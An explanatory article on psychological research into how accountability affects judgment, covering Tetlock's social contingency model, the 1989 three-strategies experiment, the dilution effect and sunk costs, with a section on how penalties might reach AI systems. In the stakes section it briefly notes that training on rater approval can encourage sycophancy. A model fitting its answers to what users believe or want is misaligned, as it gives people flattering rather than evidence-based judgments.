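# Accountability pressure and the quality of judgment in humans and AI

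## What accountability, stakes and judgment quality mean

In psychological research on judgment, accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone who may reward or penalize them. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has run experiments on accountability since the early 1980s, and Jennifer Lerner later joined him in interpreting the mixed results. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the literature to determine when accountability reduces a bias in judgment, has no effect on it or makes it worse. The same question now arises for AI systems, because developers train them on ratings of their answers, users can threaten them or promise them rewards, and courts can make somebody pay for harm the systems cause.

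Suppose an intelligence analyst has to estimate the chance that a country is secretly building a nuclear weapon. On Monday she must defend her estimate to the head of her division, who has told the whole office that the country is building one. On Thursday she must defend a similar estimate about another country to a panel of reviewers whose views she can't find out. Her evidence is equally good on both days. On Monday she can please her division head by moving her estimate toward his view, which is conformity, but on Thursday she doesn't know what estimate would please the reviewers. Tetlock's experiments suggest that people who don't know their audience's views are more likely to look for flaws in their own reasoning before anyone else can, a habit he called preemptive self-criticism.

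### Who answers to whom, and for what

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on how to manage intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) define accountability by asking "Who must answer to whom for what", under which ground rules, and with what consequences for meeting or missing the standard. The audience is the person or body to whom the analyst must answer. The ground rules include whether she learns before or after forming her view that she will have to defend it, and whether her audience tolerates dissent.

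Changing any one of these terms can change the result. The audience may be the analyst's superior or her peer, may cooperate with her or attack her, and may react mildly to a mistake or end her career over it. Some of these differences affect only what she is willing to put in writing, and others affect how she reasons in private. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that accountability is "not a single independent variable", and that most forms of it do not improve judgment. A manager who wants more accountability therefore still has to decide which kind.

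People can be held accountable for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). The US Director of National Intelligence's 2007 standards for analysts lean heavily toward process. They require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumption and consider alternatives. Only the last of the eight standards requires accuracy, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) observes that most real arrangements mix the two. Some banks, for instance, pay traders for their profits but cap the risks they may take, so a trader who makes a large profit can still be fired for exceeding the limits.

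### The ingredients of accountability

Even the simplest experiment on accountability changes several things at once. Lerner and Tetlock distinguished four: another person is present, that person knows who made the judgment, that person will evaluate it, and the judge has to give reasons. Our analyst faces all four in both meetings. A camera over her desk would add little besides observation, and an unsigned memo explaining her estimate would give her reasons without identifying her.

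*Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002) tested parts of accountability separately. Students wrote a one-page essay on a question such as whether the United States should explore Saturn, then graded it themselves. Some expected to defend their grades to "Chris Becker", supposedly a prize-winning doctoral student in logic and composition. In the third experiment, students who did not have to defend their grades gave themselves an average of 8.27 on a scale where 11 is the top mark. Those who expected to defend their grades under their own names averaged 7.21. Those who had to write Becker an anonymous justification averaged 7.94, which was not reliably different from the average for students who had nothing to defend.

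Telling anonymous students that they would have to justify their grades had little effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because 21 of the 49 who answered a check question said they would not have to justify them. These students had either missed the instruction or not taken it seriously.

A fourth experiment varied Becker's character and found that students graded themselves lower only when they had to defend their grades by name to a critical evaluator. Students who had to defend their grades to a Becker with a reputation for judging every sentence gave themselves an average of 6.37. Those who expected a relaxed Becker who would form no impression of them averaged 7.78, almost the same as the overall average for students with nothing to defend (7.79). Anonymous students with nothing to defend averaged 8.08 even when Becker was described as harsh.

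The ingredients of accountability also affect what people outside the laboratory say they would do. In *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015) showed 318 employees modified versions of screens from a sensitive records system they used every day. The screens included cues to the user's identity and signs that someone was monitoring or evaluating their use of the system. These features made employees feel more accountable, and those who felt more accountable reported less intention to look up records against the rules in imagined situations. The study did not measure actual violations.

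### Having something to lose

A stake is something the judge stands to gain or lose by a judgment. Stakes and accountability are easy to confuse because they usually occur together, but either can occur alone. Someone who bets on a horse can lose money without having to explain the choice to anyone. Sedikides's students had to explain themselves to a stranger who had no power over them, so they were accountable but had no material stake.

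Accountability usually implies some consequence for a poor answer, though not always a material one. *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, a study of group emotions and attitudes to civilian casualties in war, gives a range from scornful looks to the loss of one's livelihood or life. Embarrassment is a small stake, and nobody can remove it entirely from an experiment in which one person faces another. Vance and colleagues instead distinguished accountability from deterrence by how each works. Deterrence leads people to weigh benefits against drawbacks, chiefly the penalty, whereas accountability works mainly through the wish to keep a good self-image and the approval of others, so it can have an effect even without a penalty.

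Economists have a compact way of writing a stake down. Tetlock and Mellers borrowed it from agency theory, which studies how one party can get another to act in its interest. Suppose the value of an analyst's work is *y* = *a* + *e*, where *a* is her effort and *e* is luck. Suppose her pay is *w* = *s* + *by*, a fixed salary *s* plus a bonus at rate *b*. Substituting gives

*w* = *s* + *ba* + *be*.

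The size of her stake is *b*. Raising it increases the rewards for effort and luck by the same factor, and forecasting world politics involves a great deal of luck. If *b* is zero, she has no money at stake on her forecasts, though she may still have to justify her methods to a demanding panel. No one can observe *y* directly, so employers have to base pay on a substitute measure. Tetlock and Mellers recount that when the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, the managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services before receiving them.

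Three sources of stakes matter for comparing people and AI. A sanction is a penalty imposed on the judge for a judgment, such as a demotion after a bad forecast. Liability is a legal duty to answer or pay for harm that a judgment causes, as when a doctor pays damages for a missed diagnosis. Evaluator approval, which applies to AI, is a favorable rating of an answer, by a person or another model, that developers use to train a system or choose between systems. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training on their ratings can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants despite contrary evidence.

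### What counts as a good judgment

Judgment quality is how well a judgment fits the evidence or a stated standard. It is separate from how well the audience receives the judgment, since a manager may be pleased with a bad estimate. Researchers measure quality in several ways, and the results do not always match.

The simplest measure of judgment quality is error against a standard. If an analyst says a country has 20 warheads and it has 30, she is off by 10. A yes-or-no call can be wrong in two ways. A miss is failing to report a weapons program that exists, and a false alarm is reporting one that does not. Tetlock and Mellers describe three forecasters who are equally good at telling real programs from innocent ones but differ in how readily they report one. One tolerates many false alarms to avoid a single miss, another does the reverse, and the third weighs the two errors equally. An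 agency that punishes misses severely will push all its analysts toward false alarms. It will then miss fewer programs even though nobody has become better at reading the evidence, so researchers who count only one kind of error can mistake a shift in caution for a gain in skill.

Calibration applies to probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. This property is useful but weak. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, she could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

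A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probability estimates under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The usual example charges a penalty of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For someone whose real belief is *q*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

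Only the first term on the right depends on what she reports, and it is zero when *p* = *q*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The squaring is essential because a penalty equal to the distance between *p* and *x* would reward exaggeration. Under that rule, a forecaster who is 70% sure would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%.

Much of Tetlock's own evidence uses a different measure, integrative complexity, which scores from 1 to 7 how many perspectives a person's reasoning recognizes and how well it connects them. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) illustrates the scoring with real answers about capital punishment. A student who called it barbaric, cited the commandment against killing and could not see why anyone disagreed scored 1. One who felt that some crimes demand death but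 worried about executing an innocent person scored 3, for recognizing two considerations without connecting them. A score of 5 went to a student who traced the disagreement to the different standpoints of victims and criminals, and supported the penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt.

That scale does not test whether the conclusion is right. Someone could carefully weigh six considerations against one another and have the facts wrong in all six, and on capital punishment there is no outcome to check the answer against. Complex thinking can even make judgment worse. Tetlock and Mellers cite a 1989 experiment in which accountability made people more easily distracted by cues that carried little information, a natural risk of trying to take everything into account. Wording can also make reasoning seem more complex than it is. Tetlock told Beck that he scored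 presidents' speeches as more complex when they were full of words like "however" and "although", and a language model can produce as many of those words as it is asked for.

### What it could mean to sanction an AI

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it has written a whole answer. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict enormous amounts of existing text. In training by reward, which comes afterward, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it. A different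 prompt can change the answer completely, but it leaves the weights unchanged for the next user's conversation.

People who use AI at work can be accountable in the ordinary human way. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* is about a case of this kind: a teacher takes a suggestion from a chatbot, decides what to do with it, and may have to justify the decision to the school. The harder case is the one in which the system itself is supposed to have something to lose. A penalty could reach it in three ways:

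- A prompt states a penalty, for instance that a wrong answer will lead to the model's replacement.
- Developers give certain answers a low score in training, and the weights change so that such answers become rarer.
- An operator takes away something the system uses, such as computing time, a budget or access to tools, or shuts it down.

The prompt comes closest to the human experiments, since Sedikides's students also reacted only to an announcement. Its claim need not be true to have an effect, and it leaves no trace in the weights when the conversation ends. Low scores in training do change the weights, and they can affect later answers even if no prompt mentions a penalty, so the model need not represent anyone as waiting to judge it. Taking away computing time or shutting a system down is the most literal loss of the three, but it can influence a judgment beforehand only if the prompt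 mentions the possibility or earlier training has made the system's answers depend on it. Otherwise, shutting down a model after a bad forecast only prevents it from making more forecasts.

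## Three ways people respond when they must justify a judgment

The prospect of a critic or a penalty can improve a judgment only through how the person making it prepares. By the mid-1980s, experiments had produced conflicting findings about how people do this. Negotiators who had to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise, probably because they wanted to look tough. Subjects in several of Tetlock's experiments weighed evidence more evenly when they expected to defend their conclusions. And some decision-makers who had to explain a failing policy to a skeptical board put even more money into it. In a 1985 essay, Tetlock set out his social contingency model to try to predict which of these responses a given situation will produce.

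### The decision-maker as a politician

Tetlock thought that psychologists had learned a lot about how people judge alone in a laboratory but had nearly ignored that most people have to explain their decisions to somebody. He proposed treating the decision-maker as a politician. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his essay, he assumed that everyone faces demands to account for their conduct, and that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those who make them. He also assumed, as was common in psychology at the time, that people prefer to save mental effort, other things being equal.

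These assumptions lead to different behavior in different situations. If the intelligence analyst knows her division head's view and has not yet formed her own, the easiest way to win his approval is to adopt his view. Tetlock called this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. It saves her the work of weighing the evidence and the trouble of an argument.

If the analyst can't find out what the panel thinks, she can't tailor her answer to its views. Objections could come from any direction, so she tries to think of them in advance. On Tetlock's account, she engages in this preemptive self-criticism because the easier option is unavailable, and she would probably tailor her answer if someone told her what the panel believed.

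Suppose instead that she has already put her estimate in writing. If she now moves toward her audience's view, she will seem unwilling to stand by her judgment, and if she looks for flaws in an estimate she can't withdraw, she will only give her critics arguments. Her most attractive option is defensive bolstering, which means collecting reasons why she was right all along.

People can also mix these responses. The analyst might guess what the panel thinks, shift her judgment toward that guess and still prepare for objections. Or she could choose a figure near the middle of the scale so that nobody can disagree with her sharply, which takes hardly any thought. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities in 1989. A model that allows mixtures can explain almost any result afterward, so the useful test is whether it predicts people's main response from whether they know the audience's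 views and whether they have already committed themselves.

Tetlock tested the first of these in 1983. People who expected to justify their views to someone they knew to be liberal or conservative shifted their stated positions toward that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. People who didn't know their audience's views kept their positions and thought in more complex ways.

### The 1989 experiment

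The 1989 experiment added commitment as a variable. Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 325 subjects to eight conditions and asked them all about four policies: affirmative action quotas, charging tuition at the University of California, a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. Subjects had five minutes to write their thoughts and feelings about each issue. They also rated each policy on three 7-point scales, from unfair to fair, foolish to wise, and bad to good. Half wrote their thoughts before rating the policies and half afterward.

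The experimenter told a quarter of the subjects that all their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another subject in a taped conversation. Some of them knew nothing about their partner's views, some heard that the partner was consistently liberal, and the rest heard that the partner was consistently conservative. All the accountable subjects learned about the conversation before they wrote or rated anything.

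Accountable subjects knew that their partner would see their ratings, but the experimenter promised all subjects that nobody could trace their written thoughts to them. The thoughts should therefore show how people reasoned, while the ratings should show what they were willing to say. This works only if subjects believed the promise. Even if they did, someone who writes notes just before an argument may be rehearsing as much as reflecting.

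Two scorers rated the thoughts for integrative complexity on the 1-to-7 scale. One of them didn't know the hypotheses or which condition each subject was in, and the researchers used that scorer's figure whenever the two disagreed. They also measured how one-sided the thoughts were by dividing the larger of the two counts, liberal or conservative, by the total number of thoughts. A subject who listed four liberal thoughts and one conservative thought would score 0.8. The averages were as follows.

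| Order of tasks | Audience | Complexity (1 to 7) | One-sidedness (0 to 1) | Stated position (1 to 7, higher is more liberal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts first | None | 1.56 | 0.82 | 4.80 |
| Thoughts first | Unknown views | 2.05 | 0.75 | 4.68 |
| Thoughts first | Liberal | 1.66 | 0.82 | 5.49 |
| Thoughts first | Conservative | 1.76 | 0.74 | 4.37 |
| Ratings first | None | 1.64 | 0.86 | 4.64 |
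| Ratings first | Unknown views | 1.39 | 0.88 | 4.50 |
| Ratings first | Liberal | 1.32 | 0.92 | 4.71 |
| Ratings first | Conservative | 1.47 | 0.90 | 4.67 |

Among subjects who wrote their thoughts first, those facing an unknown audience showed the most complex reasoning. They averaged 2.05 for complexity, about half a point more than subjects with no audience, and also scored reliably higher than subjects facing a liberal or conservative audience. The pattern was clear on three of the four issues and weaker, but in the same direction, on tuition.

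Subjects who knew their partner's politics shifted their positions toward the partner's. Compared with subjects who had no audience, they were 0.69 points more liberal with a liberal partner and 0.43 points more conservative with a conservative one. The shift to the right may have been smaller because of the subjects' own political leanings, as they listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones.

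Subjects facing an unknown audience averaged 4.68, close to the 4.80 of those with no audience. Perhaps few of them chose the middle of the scale to avoid effort, but the average would also have stayed about the same if strong supporters and strong opponents of a policy had both moved toward the middle.

When subjects gave their ratings first, accountability had the opposite effect on complexity. Those with no audience averaged 1.64, and every accountable group scored lower. The fall was clear for the unknown and liberal audiences but doubtful for the conservative one. For that group, the paper reports a 5% probability of so large a fall arising by chance, which fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 10%.

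The order of the tasks also changed what people wrote. Subjects who had already given their ratings listed more liberal thoughts than those who hadn't (2.16 against 1.72), in line with the views most of them held. Their thoughts also correlated more strongly with their ratings (about 0.75 against about 0.6). They seem to have been looking for reasons to support the ratings they had just given.

The two groups with an unknown audience make the most useful comparison for anyone designing a workplace. Both knew in advance that they would have to defend their opinions to a stranger. The group that wrote its thoughts before taking a stand averaged 2.05, while the group that took a stand first averaged 1.39, and the order caused the difference. A manager who warns her staff that they will have to explain their judgments may therefore gain little if she asks for a rating first. However, nobody recorded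 what the ratings-first subjects were thinking while they marked the scales, so they may have briefly considered both sides and then written down only the side they had chosen.

Accountable subjects reported feeling more nervous than the others (4.30 out of 7, against 3.11) but also having more fun (3.93 against 3.15).

### Results that did not fit

The most surprising result was that people conformed to their audience only when they had first spent several minutes writing about the issues. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to conform whether or not they had had time to think, because conforming saves effort. But subjects who gave their ratings first hardly moved, with an average position of 4.71 before a liberal audience, 4.67 before a conservative one, and 4.64 with no audience.

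The thoughts subjects wrote down may help explain why their positions shifted. Subjects who expected a liberal partner listed an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 1.75 and 0.78 for those with no audience. Those who expected a conservative partner listed 1.49 liberal and 0.93 conservative thoughts. When the researchers adjusted statistically for these thoughts, the shifts in position shrank but did not disappear. The researchers concluded that subjects had tried to see the issue as their partner would, and that this had changed what they said about it.

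This account of conformity is more sympathetic than the original model's, but in one way more worrying. A person who agrees with the boss out of laziness might do better if somebody made her think. The students who conformed in 1989 had been thinking, but the arguments they collected had shifted toward their audience's side, so extra time would not obviously have helped them.

The experiment doesn't show how long the shifts lasted. Tetlock told Beck that people sometimes shift their views toward an audience's without noticing and sometimes do so deliberately. He used the term "elastic-band shifts" for cases where people return to their earlier views once the audience has gone. To distinguish these from real changes of mind, a researcher would have to ask the same people again in private after the conversation.

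Professionals conform too, and they usually know their audience much better than a student knows a stranger. *Do the Right Thing* simulated a meeting about advertising copy with account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

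Tetlock and colleagues also expected people who committed themselves in private to simplify their thinking to feel better about their choice, but only accountable subjects simplified after committing. Among subjects with no audience, complexity was about the same whether they rated the policies first (1.64) or wrote their thoughts first (1.56). They may still have privately bolstered their views, since they listed more liberal thoughts after giving their ratings (2.26) than before (1.75), but this did not lower their complexity scores.

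The one-sidedness scores fit the model less well than the complexity scores do. Subjects who wrote their thoughts before meeting a conservative gave as balanced a mixture of arguments (0.74) as subjects facing an unknown audience (0.75). This is probably because the group was mostly liberal, so imagining a conservative's arguments added conservative thoughts to a liberal list. Those thoughts also affected the complexity scores, because they often qualified a liberal line of argument, and qualifications raise the score. The more conservative thoughts subjects listed, the higher they scored for complexity (a correlation of 0.34), while the number of liberal thoughts made almost no difference (0.07). A known audience that disagrees with people may therefore broaden their thinking, even if it also shifts their stated position toward its own.

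Personality explained little. The researchers expected dogmatic people to be more defensive when accountable, and people anxious about their public image to conform more, but neither prediction held. Socially anxious subjects did show stronger self-criticism in one condition and stronger bolstering in another. With about 40 people in each condition and several personality scales tested, though, a couple of such results could easily be due to chance.

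Even the highest average in the experiment was low. Subjects facing an unknown audience averaged 2.05, about halfway between seeing one side of an issue (a score of 1) and recognizing a second consideration (a score of 3). No one in any condition scored 7. The experiment is good evidence that an unknown audience can broaden people's reasoning a little, but the researchers didn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell whether people's conclusions became any better.

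### Does the extra thought reduce errors?

Three other experiments by Tetlock come closer to answering that, because each used a task with a known bias. Tetlock and colleagues summarize all three.

The 1983 study of a murder trial examined the primacy effect, the tendency for early facts to influence people more than later ones. This is an error because the order of the evidence has no bearing on whether the defendant is guilty. Accountability reduced the effect by making people pay attention to all the evidence and revise their impressions when later facts contradicted them. Psych Safety notes that this worked only if people knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence. Those who found out afterward had presumably already interpreted the later facts in light of the earlier ones, and accountability could not undo that.

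In 1985 Tetlock studied overattribution, the habit of explaining people's behavior by their character or beliefs when the situation explains it better. In the standard test, subjects read an essay that argues for a position and learn that the writer was assigned that position. Most readers still infer that the writer believes it. Readers who expected to justify their judgments took more account of the assignment and so overattributed less.

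But according to the same research, people make the overattribution error more strongly when they expect only to pass on their impression to a listener who knows nothing about the subject. Such a listener needs a clear story and can't challenge it. Tetlock's subjects were more careful because they expected to justify themselves to someone who might know as much as they did and could ask about the weak points.

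In Tetlock and Kim's 1987 study of overconfidence, subjects predicted aspects of other people's personalities and stated how sure they were. Someone who is 90% sure of each prediction but gets only 70% right is overconfident by 20 points. Accountability reduced overconfidence by making subjects more aware of how complicated other people's behavior is. Tetlock and Mellers list the study among those in which accountability improved calibration. Tetlock and colleagues also note that research has found that making a judgment task more important increases overconfidence. If that holds more widely, raising the stakes and asking for reasons could have opposite effects on overconfidence in the same judgment.

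The three biases come from neglecting, respectively, the later evidence, the pressure on the writer, and the many reasons why a prediction might fail. People can correct such errors by paying closer attention to information they already have. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* similarly concludes from the wider literature that accountability reduces bias only when it comes before the task and when the bias results from people failing to use all the relevant cues and to watch their own decision process. Expecting to justify a judgment to a panel does not give an analyst missing technical knowledge, such as how centrifuges enrich uranium.

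Later researchers have found benefits in other settings. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes experiments in which accountability led accountants to rely less on rules of thumb in financial judgments, students to favor their own group less when handing out imaginary rewards, and undergraduates to show less bias against a Hispanic student in a made-up assault case. These results make it unlikely that Tetlock's findings were peculiar to his own tasks, though they still come largely from students making hypothetical decisions.

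### Standing by a failing investment

The subjects in the 1989 study who gave their ratings first had been committed for only a few minutes, and only to marks on a scale. Commitment harms judgment more when people have already spent money.

Suppose a company has spent $5 million developing a product. Finishing it will cost another $2 million, and the company now expects to earn only $1 million from selling it. The company loses $5 million if it stops and $6 million if it continues. The first $5 million is gone either way, so it should not affect the decision. Economists call such money a sunk cost. People often keep spending because they have already spent so much, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

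Accountability can worsen escalation, the tendency to put more resources into a failing policy. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, described by Tetlock and colleagues, escalation was most likely when decision-makers had insecure jobs and answered to a skeptical board of directors. They found it harder than unaccountable decision-makers to write off what they had spent and admit a mistake. The board was judging a choice they had already made, which may be why its skepticism did not help.

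A manager who keeps funding a losing project may be judging the situation correctly. Suppose she will lose her job if the project closes but has a 20% chance of keeping it if the project continues. Continuing is then a sensible bet for her, even if she knows the company will probably lose another million. The spending alone doesn't show whether she has talked herself into believing in the project or is knowingly risking the company's money to keep her job. Better reasoning would help in the first case, but in the second her employer would have to change what happens to her if she admits failure.

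Tetlock and Mellers cite Simonson and Staw's 1992 work as evidence that accountability can increase commitment to sunk costs, and connect it with the danger of judging analysts by results they don't control. An analyst who can't retreat from a bad forecast may defend it as basically right and wrong only about the timing. That defense is hard to refute because the predicted event could always happen later.

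Tetlock told Beck that when governments get stuck with policies they are responsible for, the natural response is to increase their commitment, as Lyndon Johnson did during the Vietnam War. He added that some leaders instead make tactical retreats to cut their losses.

Audiences may even reward people for escalating commitment. The title of a 2021 paper by Lerner, Dorison and Umphres describes such people as "trusted and trustworthy"; Alliance for Decision Education's *The Science of Changing Course* lists the paper among Lerner's work. If observers do trust people who stay the course, a decision-maker who wants approval has a further reason to do so, and the social contingency model suggests that she will.

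### The full list of conditions

By 1999 there were enough experiments for a general answer about when accountability makes people think harder and more critically. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that this is most likely when people learn, before they have formed any opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience that meets five conditions:

- People do not know the audience's views.
- The audience is interested in accuracy.
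- The audience is more interested in how people reach a judgment than in the particular result.
- The audience is reasonably well informed.
- The audience has a legitimate reason to ask for an explanation.

Except for legitimacy, each condition closes off an easier way to satisfy the audience. If the analyst knows what her reviewers believe, she can agree with them. If they care more about loyalty than accuracy, she can show loyalty. If they look only at the result, she has a reason to defend it whatever her methods were. Reviewers who know nothing about nuclear programs won't notice a hole in her argument, so she has less reason to search for one. Legitimacy affects whether she wants to satisfy the reviewers at all. According to a passage Beck quotes from the review, people who sense that an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may assert their views more vigorously or stop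 making an effort.

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives a shorter, popular version of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions in a passage that appears on Quotewise, a collection of quotations. He contrasts exploratory thought, an even-handed look at different points of view, with confirmatory thought, a one-sided defense of a single view. He writes that accountability increases exploratory thought only when people learn about it before forming an opinion, do not know the audience's views, and believe that the audience is well informed and interested in accuracy. This leaves out two of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, the audience's interest in process and its legitimate reason for asking. A company that followed Haidt's version could still make employees defensive by having an expert panel with unknown views judge them purely by results.

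Haidt's summary is also too strict in saying that accountability helps "only" under his conditions. Lerner and Tetlock say that careful thought is most likely under theirs, and the 1989 experiment supports this weaker wording. Subjects facing an unknown audience thought in more complex ways even though they expected to talk to another subject, whom their instructions described as neither well informed nor especially interested in accuracy.

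Other short versions leave out different conditions. The label Tetlock gave Beck is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", though he added that people need to respect the audience. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* includes the audience's legitimacy and the uncertainty about its preferences, but not how much the audience knows.

The full list describes when people think harder, but harder thinking corrects only some kinds of error. Better judgment also requires that the likely mistake be one that more attention can fix. The list combines results from many separate experiments, and the 1989 study varied only two of the conditions, the timing of commitment and knowledge of the audience's views. The list therefore doesn't show how much a manager would lose by meeting all the conditions except one.

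Some of these conditions are hard to meet in real organizations. According to Psych Safety, Tetlock's 1985 essay singled out the political scientist Alexander George's "multiple advocacy" as a promising arrangement. In it, people from different parts of an organization argue for competing policies in a structured debate. George considered it crucial that the top leaders hide their views during the debate. A new leader might manage that for a while, but staff who have worked for the same person for ten years can usually guess what she wants to hear.

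## Whether accountability helps only when the audience's views are unknown

The best-known lesson of Tetlock's research is that accountability improves judgment only when people don't know what their audience thinks. This implies both that hiding the audience's views is enough for accountability to improve judgment and that accountability doesn't improve judgment when those views are known. Either claim could be true without the other, and different experiments provide evidence on each.

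The researchers have been more careful. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, a review of later research on organizations, use "typically" rather than "only" when they report Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, criticized two simple answers to the question of when accountability helps and proposed a framework with several factors instead.

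### More effort, worse predictions

The clearest evidence that accountability can fail to help even when the audience's views are unknown comes from Tetlock's own laboratory. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, asked 160 students to predict the grade point average of a Berkeley student called Robert, on a scale where the average student scores about 3.0. The researchers told some of the students, before showing them any evidence, that they would later be interviewed on tape about the kinds of information people use to form impressions. These students did not know what the interviewer thought of Robert. The researchers promised the other students that nobody could trace their answers.

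Some students learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, either 31 or 3. Others also read that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, described himself as cheerful, and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a separate test, at least 80% of students had rated each of these extra facts as useless for predicting grades. A further group received relevant evidence that contradicted the study hours, and another received relevant evidence that supported them. The table gives the average distance between the students' predictions and 3.0.

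| What students knew about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and contradicting evidence | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Study hours and supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The irrelevant facts pulled predictions toward the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. The pull was 0.26 points for students who were not accountable and 0.51 for those who were. The same thing happened when students estimated, on an 11-point scale, how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. Irrelevant facts about the patient moved estimates toward the midpoint by 0.90 points for students who were not accountable and 2.10 for those who were.

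In statistical terms, if tennis has nothing to do with grades once we know how long Robert studies, then

E(grades | study hours, tennis) = E(grades | study hours),

where E is the best estimate given the facts after the bar. The tennis should not move the prediction at all.

With study hours alone, accountable students strayed as far from the average as the others did, and with supporting evidence they strayed further, so they were not just playing safe. They tried to use all the information they had, relevant or not. One decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial. Among students who had read the trivia, those who wrote more integratively complex impressions made more diluted predictions (the correlation between complexity and distance from the average was −0.46).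 Higher scores on the scale that Tetlock used as a sign of careful thinking about capital punishment therefore went with worse predictions here.

Tetlock and Boettger raised an objection to their own interpretation. People usually assume that what others tell them is relevant, so a researcher who mentions Robert's love life seems to be hinting that it matters. A student who expects an interview about how she used the information has even more reason to use all of it. The instructions allowed students to ignore the evidence and answer 3.0, but hardly anyone would take that as advice to use the study hours and ignore the tennis.

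Robert was also fictional, so the predictions couldn't be checked against real grades. If students overrate study hours as a guide to grades, the diluted predictions may have been more accurate. The experiment therefore shows that accountable students gave weight to facts that other students considered worthless, but it doesn't show that their predictions were less accurate.

### Errors that effort cannot correct

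In 1992 Simonson and Nye reported that accountability did not reduce some decision errors. Trying harder corrects lapses of attention, as in Tetlock's three bias experiments, but it can't give people a skill they lack.

Suppose the intelligence analyst has 1,000 suspicious sites to assess, of which 10 are weapons facilities. A test flags 90% of the real facilities and 9% of the innocent sites. That makes 9 real facilities and about 89 innocent sites, so the chance that a flagged site is real is only 9 in 98, or about 9%. An analyst who has never learned to account for how rare real facilities are may well answer 90%. If she expects to face a panel, she may check the test's manual twice and prepare a thorough defense of 90%, because expecting a panel doesn't teach her the step she left out.

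The dilution effect adds a less familiar danger, that extra effort can worsen judgment when people have no useful information to apply it to. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability had led their students to use a wider range of information without making them better at telling which of it was useful. If so, the benefit of accountability depends on the information people have. It should help a juror who would otherwise ignore half of the relevant testimony, but it may hurt a manager who has one good indicator and forty bad ones.

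An audience whose views are unknown may still have predictable preferences. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability made people avoid risks and options with unknown odds, largely regardless of whether this was sensible. People can usually guess that a cautious choice will be easier to explain, even to a stranger.

### Independence from a known audience

A 2002 experiment by Quinn and Schlenker provides a counterexample to the second claim, that accountability helps only when the audience's views are hidden. Participants first did a priming exercise designed to focus them on either getting along with others or being accurate. They then worked on a business decision and learned that another member of their group favored one solution, which was in fact a poor one. Only some participants expected to explain their decision to that person.

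Participants who were both accountable and focused on accuracy resisted the poor solution and made better decisions than the other groups, which conformed. The accuracy exercise had no such effect on people who didn't have to explain themselves, so accountability seems to have helped even though participants knew the audience's view. Perhaps people who want to be right prepare more carefully when they know they will have to disagree with someone face to face.

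A single priming experiment is weak evidence, because many priming results have failed to replicate. The colleague's advice was also deliberately bad, so anyone who ignored it scored well. If the colleague had been right, the same independence would have made decisions worse.

The 1989 three-strategies experiment slightly supports the counterexample, because expecting to meet a conservative broadened students' arguments even though it also shifted their stated positions.

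In the self-grading experiments by Sedikides and colleagues, the students knew a good deal about the qualifications of Chris Becker, the person to whom they would defend their grades, but they didn't know Becker's opinion of their essays. The experiments are therefore not another counterexample, since that opinion was the view that mattered.

These experiments are a better test of another condition on Lerner and Tetlock's list, that the audience be well informed. In the second experiment, Becker was described to some students as a prize-winning doctoral student and to others as a high-school senior on a work program. Accountable students gave themselves lower grades than unaccountable ones (7.71 against 9.43 out of 11). This drop did not differ reliably between the two descriptions, so an expert audience apparently isn't needed to make people more modest.

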